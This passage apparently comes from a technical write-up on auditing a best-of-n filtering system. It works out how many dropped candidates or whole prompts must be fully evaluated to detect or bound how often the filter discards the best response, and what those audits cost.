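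None of these methods shows how often a working system discards the best response. An operator can find out by occasionally finishing some of the dropped candidates, running F on them, and checking whether any beats the response the system returned.

Suppose a fraction q of all dropped candidates would beat the returned response. A random sample of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, n has to be about 3/q:

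| Dropped candidates that beat the winner | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic can turn an audit result into an upper limit on q. If an audit of 300 dropped candidates finds no better response, the operator can be 95% confident that q is below about 1%. If it finds two, the limit rises to about 2.1%. Both limits come from the exact binomial calculation that Jung and colleagues apply to judges.

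A small q can be misleading because it measures the share of dropped candidates that beat the returned response, while users care about how often a prompt loses its best response. In the worked example, the filter drops 90 responses per prompt and loses the best one about half the time. Yet on average only about 1.3 of the 90 beat the returned response, so q is about 1.5%. An operator who heard that 98.5% of the dropped responses were no better than the returned one might think the filter was nearly perfect.

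The alternative is to choose prompts at random and fully evaluate every response the filter dropped for each one. This measures the survival probability and the regret directly. If the filter loses the best response on 5% of prompts, an audit of 59 prompts has a 95% chance of catching at least one loss. With 90 dropped responses per prompt, that takes 59 × 90 = 5,310 full evaluations. Sampling single candidates takes about as many if each loss involves only one better dropped response, because q is then 0.05/90 and the required sample is about 5,390. Sampling single candidates is more efficient when several dropped responses beat the winner on the same prompt. Results from whole prompts are easier to interpret and can also be used to calibrate the margin.

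Either audit can run slowly in the background. In the worked example with free generation, auditing 1% of prompts in full raises the average cost per prompt by 6%, from 15 to 15.9. At that rate, completing 59 audits takes about 5,900 prompts. Measuring a loss rate takes longer than detecting one. If the true rate is 5%, auditing 100 prompts gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 475 audits.

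An operator can save money by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff, where losses are probably most common, and weighting the results to compensate. A loss found in a candidate that had a 1/10 chance of selection counts as ten. But the lowest-scoring candidates also need a reasonable chance of selection. Otherwise the audit will rarely include the responses that P badly underrates, which a wider margin would also miss.

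The count can be wrong for two reasons. If F is a judge whose scores vary between runs, the highest of 90 new scores will sometimes beat the winner's by luck, so the operator should score both responses again before recording a loss. If a branching search dropped an unfinished response, the operator has to generate several endings for it and may still miss a good one that the model rarely writes.
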